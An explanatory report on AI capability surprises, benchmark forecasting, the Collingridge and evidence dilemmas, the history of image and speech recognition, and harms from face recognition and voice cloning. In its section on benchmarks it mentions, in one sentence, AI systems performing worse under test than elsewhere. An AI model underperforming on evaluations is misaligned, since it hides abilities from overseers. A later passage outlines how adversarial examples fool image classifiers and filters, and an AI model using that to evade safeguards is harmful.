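# AI capability surprises and the regulation of risks that have not yet materialised

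## Surprises, forecasts and risks that have not yet caused harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do things for which people normally need intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or writing software. Engineers train a modern system instead of writing out the rules it follows. During training, the program adjusts itself over a very large number of examples until its outputs come close to the ones its makers want. The makers therefore often learn what a system can do only by testing it after building it, and more than once a system has done better than well-informed people expected. A capability surprise is an AI result that arrives well before, or scores well above, what such people had forecast.

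Some of these abilities could do damage. A system that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and people who want to break in. Governments must then decide whether to regulate a danger before it has hurt anyone. This problem is older than AI, and the vocabulary for it comes from technology policy, environmental law, AI testing and the study of forecasting.

### Benchmarks and human baselines

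Researchers usually measure an AI system's abilities with a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks are fixed, so researchers can compare different systems, or this year's systems with last year's. Cybench, for example, consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and a system's score is the percentage it solves.

A score of 60% means little on its own, so researchers give the same tasks to people, whose score is called the human baseline. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, built this comparison into the scoring of RE-Bench, its benchmark of seven open-ended machine learning problems. A system scores 0 if it does no better than the starting code and 1 if it matches METR's human experts.

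A human baseline depends on who took the test and under what conditions. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) compares AI systems' predictions of future events with those of the general public and of "superforecasters", people with a long record of good predictions. A system could beat the public and still lose to the superforecasters. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, developers should state how many people took the human version of the test and how it differed from the version the AI took. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell what a claim of "human level" means.

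High test scores can also overstate how useful a system is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons: the system may have seen the questions during training, multiple-choice formats let it reach the right answer by shortcuts, and simplified tests leave out the complications of real work. Tests can understate a system's abilities too, because results depend on how testers phrase a task, and in some experiments systems have performed worse under test than elsewhere. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a dangerous ability is absent.

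### When a result counts as a surprise

People don't reliably remember what they expected, so the evidence worth having is a forecast that someone wrote down beforehand. A useful forecast assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes rather than giving a single number.

Suppose that in January the best AI system solves 20 of the 100 puzzles in a translation benchmark, and Ana, who follows the field, forecasts the best score at the end of the year. Her median is 40, which means she thinks the score is equally likely to be higher or lower than that. Her 90% interval runs from 28 to 60, with a 5% chance of a score below 28 and a 5% chance of one above 60. If the best score in December is 48, her median was somewhat low, but the result is within her interval. A score of 75 would be a surprise, which anyone could confirm by comparing it with the interval.

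Yes-or-no questions work much the same way. Suppose professional translators average 70 on the puzzles, and Ana gave a 2% chance that an AI system would beat that average within the year. If a system scores 75 in that time, something she thought very unlikely has happened.

One such miss does not make Ana a bad forecaster, because one outcome in ten will fall outside even intervals that are exactly right. But if eight of 20 outcomes fall outside her intervals, seven of them above, her intervals are too narrow and she expects progress to be slower than it is.

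Ana also can't protect herself by answering 50% every time, because scoring rules penalise vagueness. A scored forecast is one that someone makes in advance and later compares with the outcome using a fixed rule. A common rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and lower scores are better. Ana gave a 2% probability to an event that happened, so her score is (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96, close to the worst possible. An answer of 50% would have scored 0.25, and a confident 95% would have scored 0.0025.

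A real set of forecasts is less tidy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The results for four of the survey's benchmarks were as follows.

| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Best score at the time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
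| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in Python software | 55.0% (71.7% after OpenAI's o3 model) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on RE-Bench, a little too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. Based on the reasons some of them gave, Epoch AI suspects two mistakes on Cybench. Some forecasters did not extend the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. Forecasting a benchmark result partly involves predicting whether anyone will run the test and publish the result.

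A median forecast alone does not show whether a miss of 20 points was a surprise, because that depends on how wide an interval the forecasters would have given. It also depends on who was forecasting. The respondents came mainly through a newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. A result that barely surprised them could still have greatly surprised legislators.

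### From a laboratory result to harm

People discussing AI progress often treat three events as one: a system shows an ability in a laboratory, many people start using it, and someone is harmed. These events can be years apart, and the harm may never happen.

The delay between an AI system's ability and its wide use varies considerably. According to Bengio and colleagues, programming assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that matched doctors' accuracy in research settings often needed three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. Some harms can occur before AI is widely used. A fall in wages across a profession would require many employers to adopt AI, but a single criminal group could attack a hospital's computers with one system.

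Forecasters' accuracy also differs between benchmarks and real-world effects. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, reviewed earlier AI forecasts and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and slightly overestimated economic indicators, although the economic error was small enough to be due to chance. In the 2025 survey, however, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was too low. It was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, a proportionally larger miss than any in the table. An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the miss but, in Epoch AI's estimate, not all of it. This evidence suggests that a surprise on a benchmark does not reliably indicate how fast real-world effects will follow.

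An early laboratory result gives governments less time to prepare for any harm that follows. If a government expected a dangerous ability in 2030 and it appears in 2026, the government has lost four years to prepare. The result does not show that harm will follow, because that depends on whether anyone wants to misuse the ability, whether they have the money, materials and access they would also need, and what defenders do with the same systems.

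One question in the survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median answer was a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise it. The forecasters thought the change was unlikely but didn't rule it out. The event they misjudged was a company's assessment of what a model could help someone do, not an attack.

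An unmaterialised risk is a possible harm for which there is an argument or a laboratory result, but no recorded case in the world. Such a risk may be remote or very likely, because the term refers only to whether cases have been recorded. Fraud with cloned voices is no longer an unmaterialised risk. Bengio and colleagues cite documented cases in which scammers posed as executives or family members and tricked victims into sending money. They also warn that systematic data on AI-related harms remain limited for most risks, so a lack of recorded cases sometimes reflects poor record-keeping.

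### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described the general difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people could easily change its course, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Collingridge called this the information problem. By the time they know enough, businesses, habits and industries have grown up around the technology and made it hard to change, which is the power problem. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". For example, planners in a city with suburbs, shops and jobs laid out around the car know a great deal about traffic, but they can do much less about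 it than they could have done in 1910.

Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma of control, most of which aim at decisions that people can correct later. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer designs that tolerate mistakes, and be wary of systems that consist of a few very large units and specialised, expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

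The most widely backed statement of the problem for AI is a report published in February 2026 and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is the second in a series that governments started at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations, and its evidence stops before December 2025, so parts of it may already be out of date.

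The report calls the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. If a government acts early, it may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, which can become entrenched. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it leaves people exposed in the meantime. The emphasis differs slightly from that of Collingridge, who warned that delay leads to a loss of the power to steer a technology. The report is concerned mainly with the harm that may occur during the wait. It also applies to regulation his worry that early choices about technology become difficult to undo.

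Waiting does not guarantee evidence, either. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma partly to gaps in the science, which more research may close, and partly to companies not disclosing their training data, the safety problems they met during development and the results of their internal tests. That information stays private until the company publishes it or a law requires disclosure. Several governments, including those of China, the European Union and the United States, have begun to introduce measures meant to bring out such evidence sooner, including safety evaluations, public disclosures and incident reporting.

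How long a government can afford to wait depends on how fast AI improves, and here the report offers a range instead of a single forecast. It sets out four scenarios for 2030, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up, and treats them all as plausible:

- Progress stalls. Systems quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of supervision. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.
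- Progress slows. Systems become useful assistants that can carry out longer tasks on a computer, but they still lack robust abilities to learn new skills.
- Progress continues at its recent pace. Systems complete many professional tasks, of the sort done on a computer, that might take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates, partly because AI contributes to AI research. Systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, although they mostly still lag in physical ones.

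Experts disagree about which of these is most likely. A rule designed for the wrong one would be far too weak if progress accelerated, or would impose high and unnecessary costs if progress plateaued.

### Acting too soon, waiting too long

A government can therefore err by acting on a risk that never materialises, which wastes money, causes delays and stops useful products from being built. It can also err by failing to act before a risk materialises and causes harm. Bengio and colleagues describe the corresponding errors of judgement about the technology as overreacting to technical advances that may never lead to practical applications and underestimating abilities that emerge quickly.

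It is often hard to tell afterwards which error a government made, or whether it made one. If a country restricts something and no harm follows, the rule may have prevented the harm, or there may have been no harm to prevent. Outcomes also depend on luck, so spending a modest sum to guard against a 10% chance of disaster can be a sound decision even if no disaster occurs, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down.

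The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for deciding under this kind of uncertainty. Its standard wording comes from Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

The United Nations wording of the principle is narrower than its reputation suggests. It removes one excuse for delay, but it does not oblige a government to act on every suspicion or require makers to prove a product safe before selling it. Because measures must be cost-effective, a government can reject one that costs too much for what it achieves. Critics of precaution mostly have stronger versions in mind, some of which do put the burden of proof on whoever introduces a technology. The United Nations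 text also concerns damage to the environment, so people who apply it to AI are extending its reasoning to a subject its drafters were not considering.

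## Image and speech recognition reach human error rates

People can name the objects in a photograph, or follow a conversation over a bad telephone line, without noticing how they do it. Nobody could write down the rules they use, so engineers could not program them, and for decades computers did both tasks badly. Between about 2009 and 2017, the error rate of the best systems on the best-known benchmark for each task fell to roughly the rate that researchers had measured for people. Both advances came from large neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units connected by adjustable numbers. Both human error rates were based on very few people, and two companies disagreed about the rate for speech.

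### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Jia Deng and colleagues introduced in 2009. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, with names taken from an existing database of English words. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest based on the collection, which began in 2010. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million images from 1,000 of the categories, then ran them on test images without seeing the labels. The leading contest before it had 20 categories. The 1,000 categories in the ImageNet contest included more than 120 breeds of dog, so systems had to tell breeds apart as well as recognise dogs.

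Each test image had one correct label, but a system could guess five because a photograph often shows several things. If a picture of a Border collie with a tennis ball is labelled "tennis ball", a system that lists both gets it right. The top-5 error is the share of images for which the correct label is not among the five guesses.

The winning error rates below come from Russakovsky and colleagues for 2010 to 2014 and from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) for 2015.

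| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two American universities | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Convolutional network | 3.57% |

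The winners of 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features, which were formulas that summarised each patch of a picture, for example by the directions of its edges. A fairly simple program then learned which summaries went with which label. A team from Tokyo used a method of this kind in 2012 and came second with an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won by almost ten percentage points with a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet.

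The contest's earlier results give some idea of what an informed person would have expected. The winning error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011, and at that pace it would have reached 16.4% in about 2015, though two results are weak evidence of a trend. In an April 2011 blog post, Andrej Karpathy, then a student, guessed how well programs would do on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories. He labelled some of the pictures himself and got about 94% right. He thought it would be hard for programs to get above 80% and that they might eventually reach 85 to 90%. He later added a note saying that his guess was far off, because the best programs had reached 95%.

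Opinion in the field changed quickly after 2012. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined, and the vast majority used convolutional networks. By 2014 Russakovsky and colleagues expected that people would soon beat the best systems "only by use of significant effort, expertise, and time". AlexNet's 16.4% error rate was therefore the capability surprise. ResNet's 3.57% was lower, but by then people in the field were expecting something like it.

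### How a convolutional network learns

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue brightness. A convolutional network passes these numbers through a series of layers and outputs a score for each category.

The first layer consists of filters, which are small grids of numbers that the program slides across the picture. At each position, the program multiplies every number in the filter by the pixel value underneath and adds up the results. Suppose a filter has three rows of (−1, 0, 1), and a patch of a black-and-white picture has three rows of (10, 10, 200), so it is dark on the left and bright on the right. Each row gives −10 + 0 + 200 = 190, for a total of 570. On an evenly dark patch, with 10 everywhere, the total is 0. This filter therefore detects vertical edges where the picture goes from dark to bright. The program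 uses the same filter everywhere, so it can find such an edge anywhere in the picture.

The program then sets any negative totals to zero. In some layers it also keeps only the largest total in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid and makes a shift of a pixel or two matter less. The next layer slides its own filters over the first layer's output grids, so its filters respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and textures. Filters in later layers respond to larger patterns, such as a wheel or an eye. The final layers combine these responses into 1,000 scores, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities that add up to 1.

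Nobody chooses the numbers in the filters. They start out random, and training adjusts them in a loop:

1. The program runs a batch of labelled pictures through the network and notes the probability *p* that the network gives to each correct label.
2. It computes a penalty, −ln *p*. A network that spreads its bets evenly over 1,000 categories has *p* = 0.001 and a penalty of 6.9. At *p* = 0.9 the penalty is about 0.1.
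3. It works backwards from the last layer to the first and calculates how the penalty would change with a small increase in each number in the network. This step is called backpropagation.
4. It moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty. In symbols, the new value of a number *w* is *w* − η(∂L/∂*w*), where L is the average penalty for the batch and η sets the size of the step. Then it takes the next batch.

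Much of this technology was old by 2012. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) write that the basic network structures in their speech system had long been well known but had only recently become the best available. The difference was the amount of data and computation.

AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, and a network of that size can memorise a small collection of pictures and still fail on new ones. The ImageNet contest reduced this risk by supplying about 1,200 training images per category, compared with the 15 to 30 commonly used from Caltech 101, an earlier benchmark. The Toronto team also used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that no unit comes to depend on a few particular others. The team trained the network on graphics processors, chips developed for video games.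 Sliding a filter over a picture repeats the same multiplications and additions an enormous number of times, and a graphics processor can do many of them at once.

The cost of training then fell quickly. By April 2018, Howard's team could train a network to 93% accuracy on ImageNet in three hours for $25 (Howard, 2018, *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25; and CIFAR10 for USD 0.26*). GoogLeNet had won the contest with similar accuracy four years earlier. A government that noticed the 2014 result and wanted to control who could reproduce it would have had very little time. Developers used related networks for face recognition and voice cloning, and most laws on those uses came after the first harms.

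### The human score on ImageNet

Russakovsky and colleagues also measured how well people did at the contest's task. Untrained people did poorly, mostly because they didn't know the list of categories. For example, someone who didn't know that "Kelpie" was an option wouldn't choose it for a picture of that breed of dog.

The researchers therefore relied on two annotators who had practised. Each saw a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and picked five categories. The first practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, averaging about one a minute. The first annotator's error rate was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The second practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 test images and had an error rate of 12.0%, against GoogLeNet's 5.8%. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the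 right category.

The figure of about 5% usually quoted for human error is the first annotator's score. Karpathy, whose 2011 guess had been too low and who is one of the researchers behind the contest paper, says people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet". The joke is fair, because *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human", which sounds like a finding about people in general.

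The year in which machines overtook people ranges from 2013 to 2017, depending on which human score one uses. The 2013 winner already had a lower error rate than the second annotator's 12.0%, but no winner beat the first annotator's 5.1% until 2015. Of the 204 images that both annotators labelled, at least one annotator was right on all but 2.4%. No winner beat that figure until 2017, when a network called SENet reached 2.25% and the organisers retired the classification contest. These comparisons are rough, because the samples differ and 2.4% of 204 images is only five pictures.

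An error rate also does not show what kinds of mistakes were made. Replacing a person with a system like GoogLeNet would have produced about the same number of mistakes, but of different kinds. Fine distinctions between similar animals, such as breeds of dog, accounted for 37% of the first annotator's mistakes but only 7% of GoogLeNet's. Objects that were small or thin in the picture, such as an ant on the stem of a flower, accounted for 21% of GoogLeNet's mistakes but none of the annotator's. GoogLeNet also did badly on photographs with colours altered by a filter, and on sketches, statues and plush toys.

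### Speech recognition before deep networks

Speech researchers compare a transcript with what the speaker actually said and count three kinds of mistake: substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). With N for the number of words spoken, the word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "please send the red box to my aunt" and the program writes "please send a red box my aunt today". It has substituted "a" for "the", deleted "to" and inserted "today", which is three mistakes in eight spoken words, or 37.5%. All mistakes count equally, so writing "a" for "the" raises the error rate as much as leaving out "not".

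The best-known sceptic about machine transcription was John Pierce, a senior research manager at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. He set out his doubts in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. According to Furui (2015), a Japanese retrospective with the same title, Pierce argued that people hear only a small part of what others say and supply the rest from memory and expectation. On a noisy train, a native speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. A general-purpose recogniser would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, and Pierce saw no prospect of building one for some time. He also thought that special-purpose recognisers could do very little and that the research was a waste of money. Bell Laboratories stopped its work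 on speech recognition and resumed it only several years later.

Versions of Pierce's argument lasted for decades. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), also from Bell Laboratories, called transcription "arguably impossible" without some ability to understand the message. Levinson (1995), in *Speech recognition technology*, introduced two more hopeful papers, which held that machines made about ten times as many errors as people and that incremental improvements would close the gap. He thought the gap was much wider and that closing it would take a revolution in thinking. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, reported remarkable progress over ten years but said that machines were still significantly worse than people and that even minor noise could make them much worse.

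Speech recognisers of this period had two main parts. The acoustic model took short, overlapping slices of sound and estimated which speech sound each belonged to. The language model estimated which words were likely to follow one another, based largely on counts of short word sequences in a body of text. The program then searched for the sentence that best fitted both sets of estimates. Researchers kept refining this design through the 2000s, but to many outsiders they seemed stuck.

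In 2010 the writer Robert Fortner effectively declared speech recognition dead. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* quotes his claim that accuracy "flat-lined in 2001", and Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* repeats his accuracy figures of 80% for machines and up to 98% for people. A reader of Econlib (2010) pointed out that the curve Fortner had chosen, for a benchmark called Switchboard, ended in 2002. It therefore couldn't rule out later progress, which made the evidence for a plateau weaker than it looked. The trade magazine Speech Technology, in *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, objected to his using the talking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* as the standard, and likened this to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners cannot reach the moon.

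The journalist Matt Thompson made the opposite forecast in the same year. He expected automatic transcription to become "fast, free, and decent" in the near future, according to Scientific American's *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be Good Enough?* Thompson was closer than Fortner, although nobody could give his forecast a Brier score because it has no date, probability or definition of "decent".

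In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) replaced the usual statistical acoustic model with a neural network of many layers. The word error rate on a benchmark of recorded phone calls fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a cut of about a third. A vision researcher who had followed the speech literature would have had some warning of AlexNet's success at the 2012 ImageNet contest.

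### Microsoft and IBM on the Switchboard recordings

The main test of conversational speech recognition was a set of telephone calls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology assembled in 2000. In one part, Switchboard, pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in the other, CallHome, friends and family members talk about whatever they like. The best word error rate on Switchboard fell from 14% to 8.0%, then 6.6%, within a few years.

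In October 2016, seven months after the AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go, Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their speech recognition system had matched human error rates. The system combined several neural networks trained on 2,000 hours of phone calls. Graphics processors ran the acoustic models 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary processors, so training took one to three weeks instead of months.

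The Microsoft team also had to measure how well people did. Researchers commonly cited a human error rate of 4%, but the team traced this figure to a "personal communication" with no supporting evidence that anyone could check. So one week they added the test recordings, without comment, to the audio that a commercial vendor was already transcribing for Microsoft. As usual, one worker typed a transcript and a second corrected it. Their error rates were 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, and Microsoft's system did slightly better on both.

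In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) tested for IBM whether speech recognition had reached human error rates, and concluded that it had not. They hired three transcribers, chosen for the quality of their past work, who each listened to the audio three or four times. A fourth, senior transcriber then checked every transcript.

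| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best human transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

IBM's system beat both Microsoft's system and Microsoft's human transcribers on both sets of calls. IBM still reported that it had not reached human performance, because its own transcribers did better. The disagreement is small on Switchboard, where Microsoft's system beat its transcribers by 0.1 percentage points, or about 21 words in a test of about 21,400. The two human scores are far apart on CallHome, and Saon and colleagues traced much of the difference to omitted words. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times. Xiong and colleagues had suggested that professionals working under time pressure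 might skip words.

Microsoft measured the accuracy a customer ordinarily gets from a transcription service, which is the right comparison for a business deciding whether to use software instead. IBM measured something closer to what people can do when they take care, which is the better test of whether a machine hears as well as a person. Earlier research on another set of calls had found a similar spread, with error rates of 4.1 to 4.5% for very careful transcription and 9.6% for quick work. In August 2017 Microsoft reported that a newer system had reached 5.1% on Switchboard, the same error rate as IBM's best transcriber.

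Saon and colleagues raised a second problem. Researchers train speech recognition systems on recordings that include 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test, some of them in as many as eight conversations. This overlap helps explain why IBM's system came within half a point of the best transcriber on Switchboard but was 3.5 points behind on CallHome.

Pierce's letter was more accurate than its reputation suggests. He said general speech recognition was some way off, and it took more than 40 years. He was also right that guessing from context matters. In one of Microsoft's networks, a better language model cut errors by 23% with no change to the acoustic side. But he thought this guessing required something like a native speaker's intelligence. For these recordings, a program that had only learned which words tend to follow which was enough, even though it did not understand the conversation.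 Microsoft's system often transcribed "uh", which is used to show that the speaker wants to continue, as "uh-huh", which is used to tell the other person to go on. Human transcribers rarely confused the two.

### Results outside the test sets

Both benchmarks used the same or very similar test material for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether the ImageNet results would hold on new pictures. They collected a new test set from the same source, following the original procedure as closely as possible, and ran existing networks on it. The networks' first guesses were correct 11 to 14 percentage points less often than on the original test set. The networks that had done best on the old pictures also tended to do best on the new ones, so the progress was real. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably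 slightly harder, and that the networks performed poorly with even this small difference.

Deliberate interference has a much larger effect. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make a network mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker uses backpropagation, as in training, but adjusts the picture to raise the penalty instead of adjusting the network to lower it. Researchers call the resulting pictures adversarial examples. In a well-known case from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, a network labelled a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with over 99% confidence. A low error rate on ordinary photographs is therefore no evidence that a system will work when someone is trying to fool it, for example to get past a security camera or a content filter.

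For speech, the most important gap was the difference in accuracy between speakers. Awni Hannun (2017) argued in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* that recognisers worked for some people most of the time, and that the Switchboard test, with its 40 conversations between native English speakers, could not show more than that. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews from five American cities. According to RAIN News, the sample had 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems had a substantial gap.

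The averages understate the practical difference. Stanford News, in *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*, reports that the systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of short samples from Black speakers and under 2% of those from white speakers. An error rate that high makes a transcript close to useless. Koenecke and colleagues attributed the gap to the acoustic models because it was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. They recommended training on more varied speech, including African American Vernacular English.

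Even the 19% for white speakers is more than three times the rates that Microsoft and IBM had reported on Switchboard. Google announced a word error rate of 4.9% in 2017, according to Built In. A legislator who relied on that figure to judge Google's product would have badly misjudged how accurately it could transcribe speech in a courtroom or a doctor's surgery, where people already use such software to make records.

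Neither benchmark is now very informative about the best systems. The general-purpose AI models of 2025 and 2026 accept pictures as well as text, and researchers test them with questions about charts, documents and scenes instead of asking them to choose one of a thousand labels. In speech recognition, the system that led a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face in mid-2025 had an average word error rate of about 5.6% across eight sets of English recordings. Its rate was below 2% on clear audiobook readings and about 10% on recordings of meetings.

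## Face recognition and cloned voices: rules made after the harm

The convolutional networks that won the ImageNet contest also made face recognition accurate enough for police to rely on, and related networks learned to imitate voices as well as transcribe them. Most rules on both uses came after the first harms, but the delays varied widely. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, published a ruling on cloned voices 18 days after New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice. Detroit agreed to new police rules more than four years after the arrest there of Robert Williams, the first person publicly reported to have been arrested because of a false face match.

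### Falling error rates and uneven mistakes

Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. Its developers train it so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. To identify a stranger, the software compares the stranger's list with the list for every photograph in a database and picks the closest ones. Some face will always be the closest, even if the stranger is not in the database.

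The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement laboratory, tested such searches in 2010, 2014 and 2018. A search failed if the database held another picture of the person and the software did not return it. NIST (2018) reported failure rates of 5%, 4% and 0.2% for the three years. The last test covered 127 programs from 39 developers and used a database of 26.6 million photographs that the developers never saw. About 25 developers outperformed the best program of 2014, and all the top performers used convolutional networks. Because the failure rate fell only slightly between 2010 and 2014, the earlier results gave little warning of the twentyfold drop that followed.

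These failures are missed matches, whereas wrongful arrests come from false matches. If a program mistook one stranger in a million for the person in the picture, a search of 26.6 million photographs would turn up about 27 wrong faces. A blurry picture from a shop camera makes mistakes more likely because it shows less of the detail that distinguishes similar people.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured how much the accuracy of face analysis depended on who was in the picture. Existing test collections were poorly suited to this because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. The researchers built a new collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. The researchers then tested programs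 from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female.

The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The portraits had steady lighting and little variation in pose, so awkward camera angles can't explain the gap.

The study measured how accurately software guessed a person's sex, not how often it matched a face to the wrong person in a database. But Buolamwini and Gebru described how software could misidentify someone from security footage and lead police to accuse the wrong person. No such case was yet on the public record. They could also cite research from 2012 which found that systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. By 2016, police face recognition networks included at least 117 million Americans.

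### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a thief took several watches from a shop in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, whose software returned an expired driving licence photograph of Robert Williams as a possible match. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, says in its case summary *Williams v. City of Detroit* that police then showed a photo line-up to a security contractor who had not been in the shop that day and had only watched the same poor footage. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two daughters, and held him for 30 hours.

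A line-up of this kind isn't independent of the software match. The software selects people who resemble the thief, so a witness who remembers the thief is likely to choose the same face. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes another case, in Jacksonville, Florida, where software rated Jalil Richardson an 85% match for a man selling a stolen car. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. The only other investigative step that Reason identified was a photo line-up. Richardson spent 86 days in custody and says that he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

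By June 2026 the ACLU had counted at least 15 people whom American police had arrested since 2019 after false face recognition matches. The true number is probably higher, because suspects don't always learn that police used the software to identify them.

Williams sued in April 2021 and settled in June 2024. Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). Under the settlement terms that the ACLU of Michigan published, police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face match or a line-up that directly follows one. They also need independent evidence before holding such a line-up.

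Later rules elsewhere have not always dealt with this weakness. Maryland's 2024 law on police face recognition did not specify what further investigation must follow a match, although the ACLU of Maryland had asked for guidance on this, according to Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026). The woman in the headline, Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, was jailed in 2021 over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited.

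### San Francisco, Clearview AI and the European Union

In May 2019, eight months before officers wrongfully arrested Robert Williams, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors banned city departments, including the police, from using face recognition. The city gave up little, since its police said they weren't using the technology. The ban did not cover private companies or federal agents. Boston passed a ban in 2020 and Minneapolis in 2021. Police can also get around such bans easily. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other forces to run searches for them.

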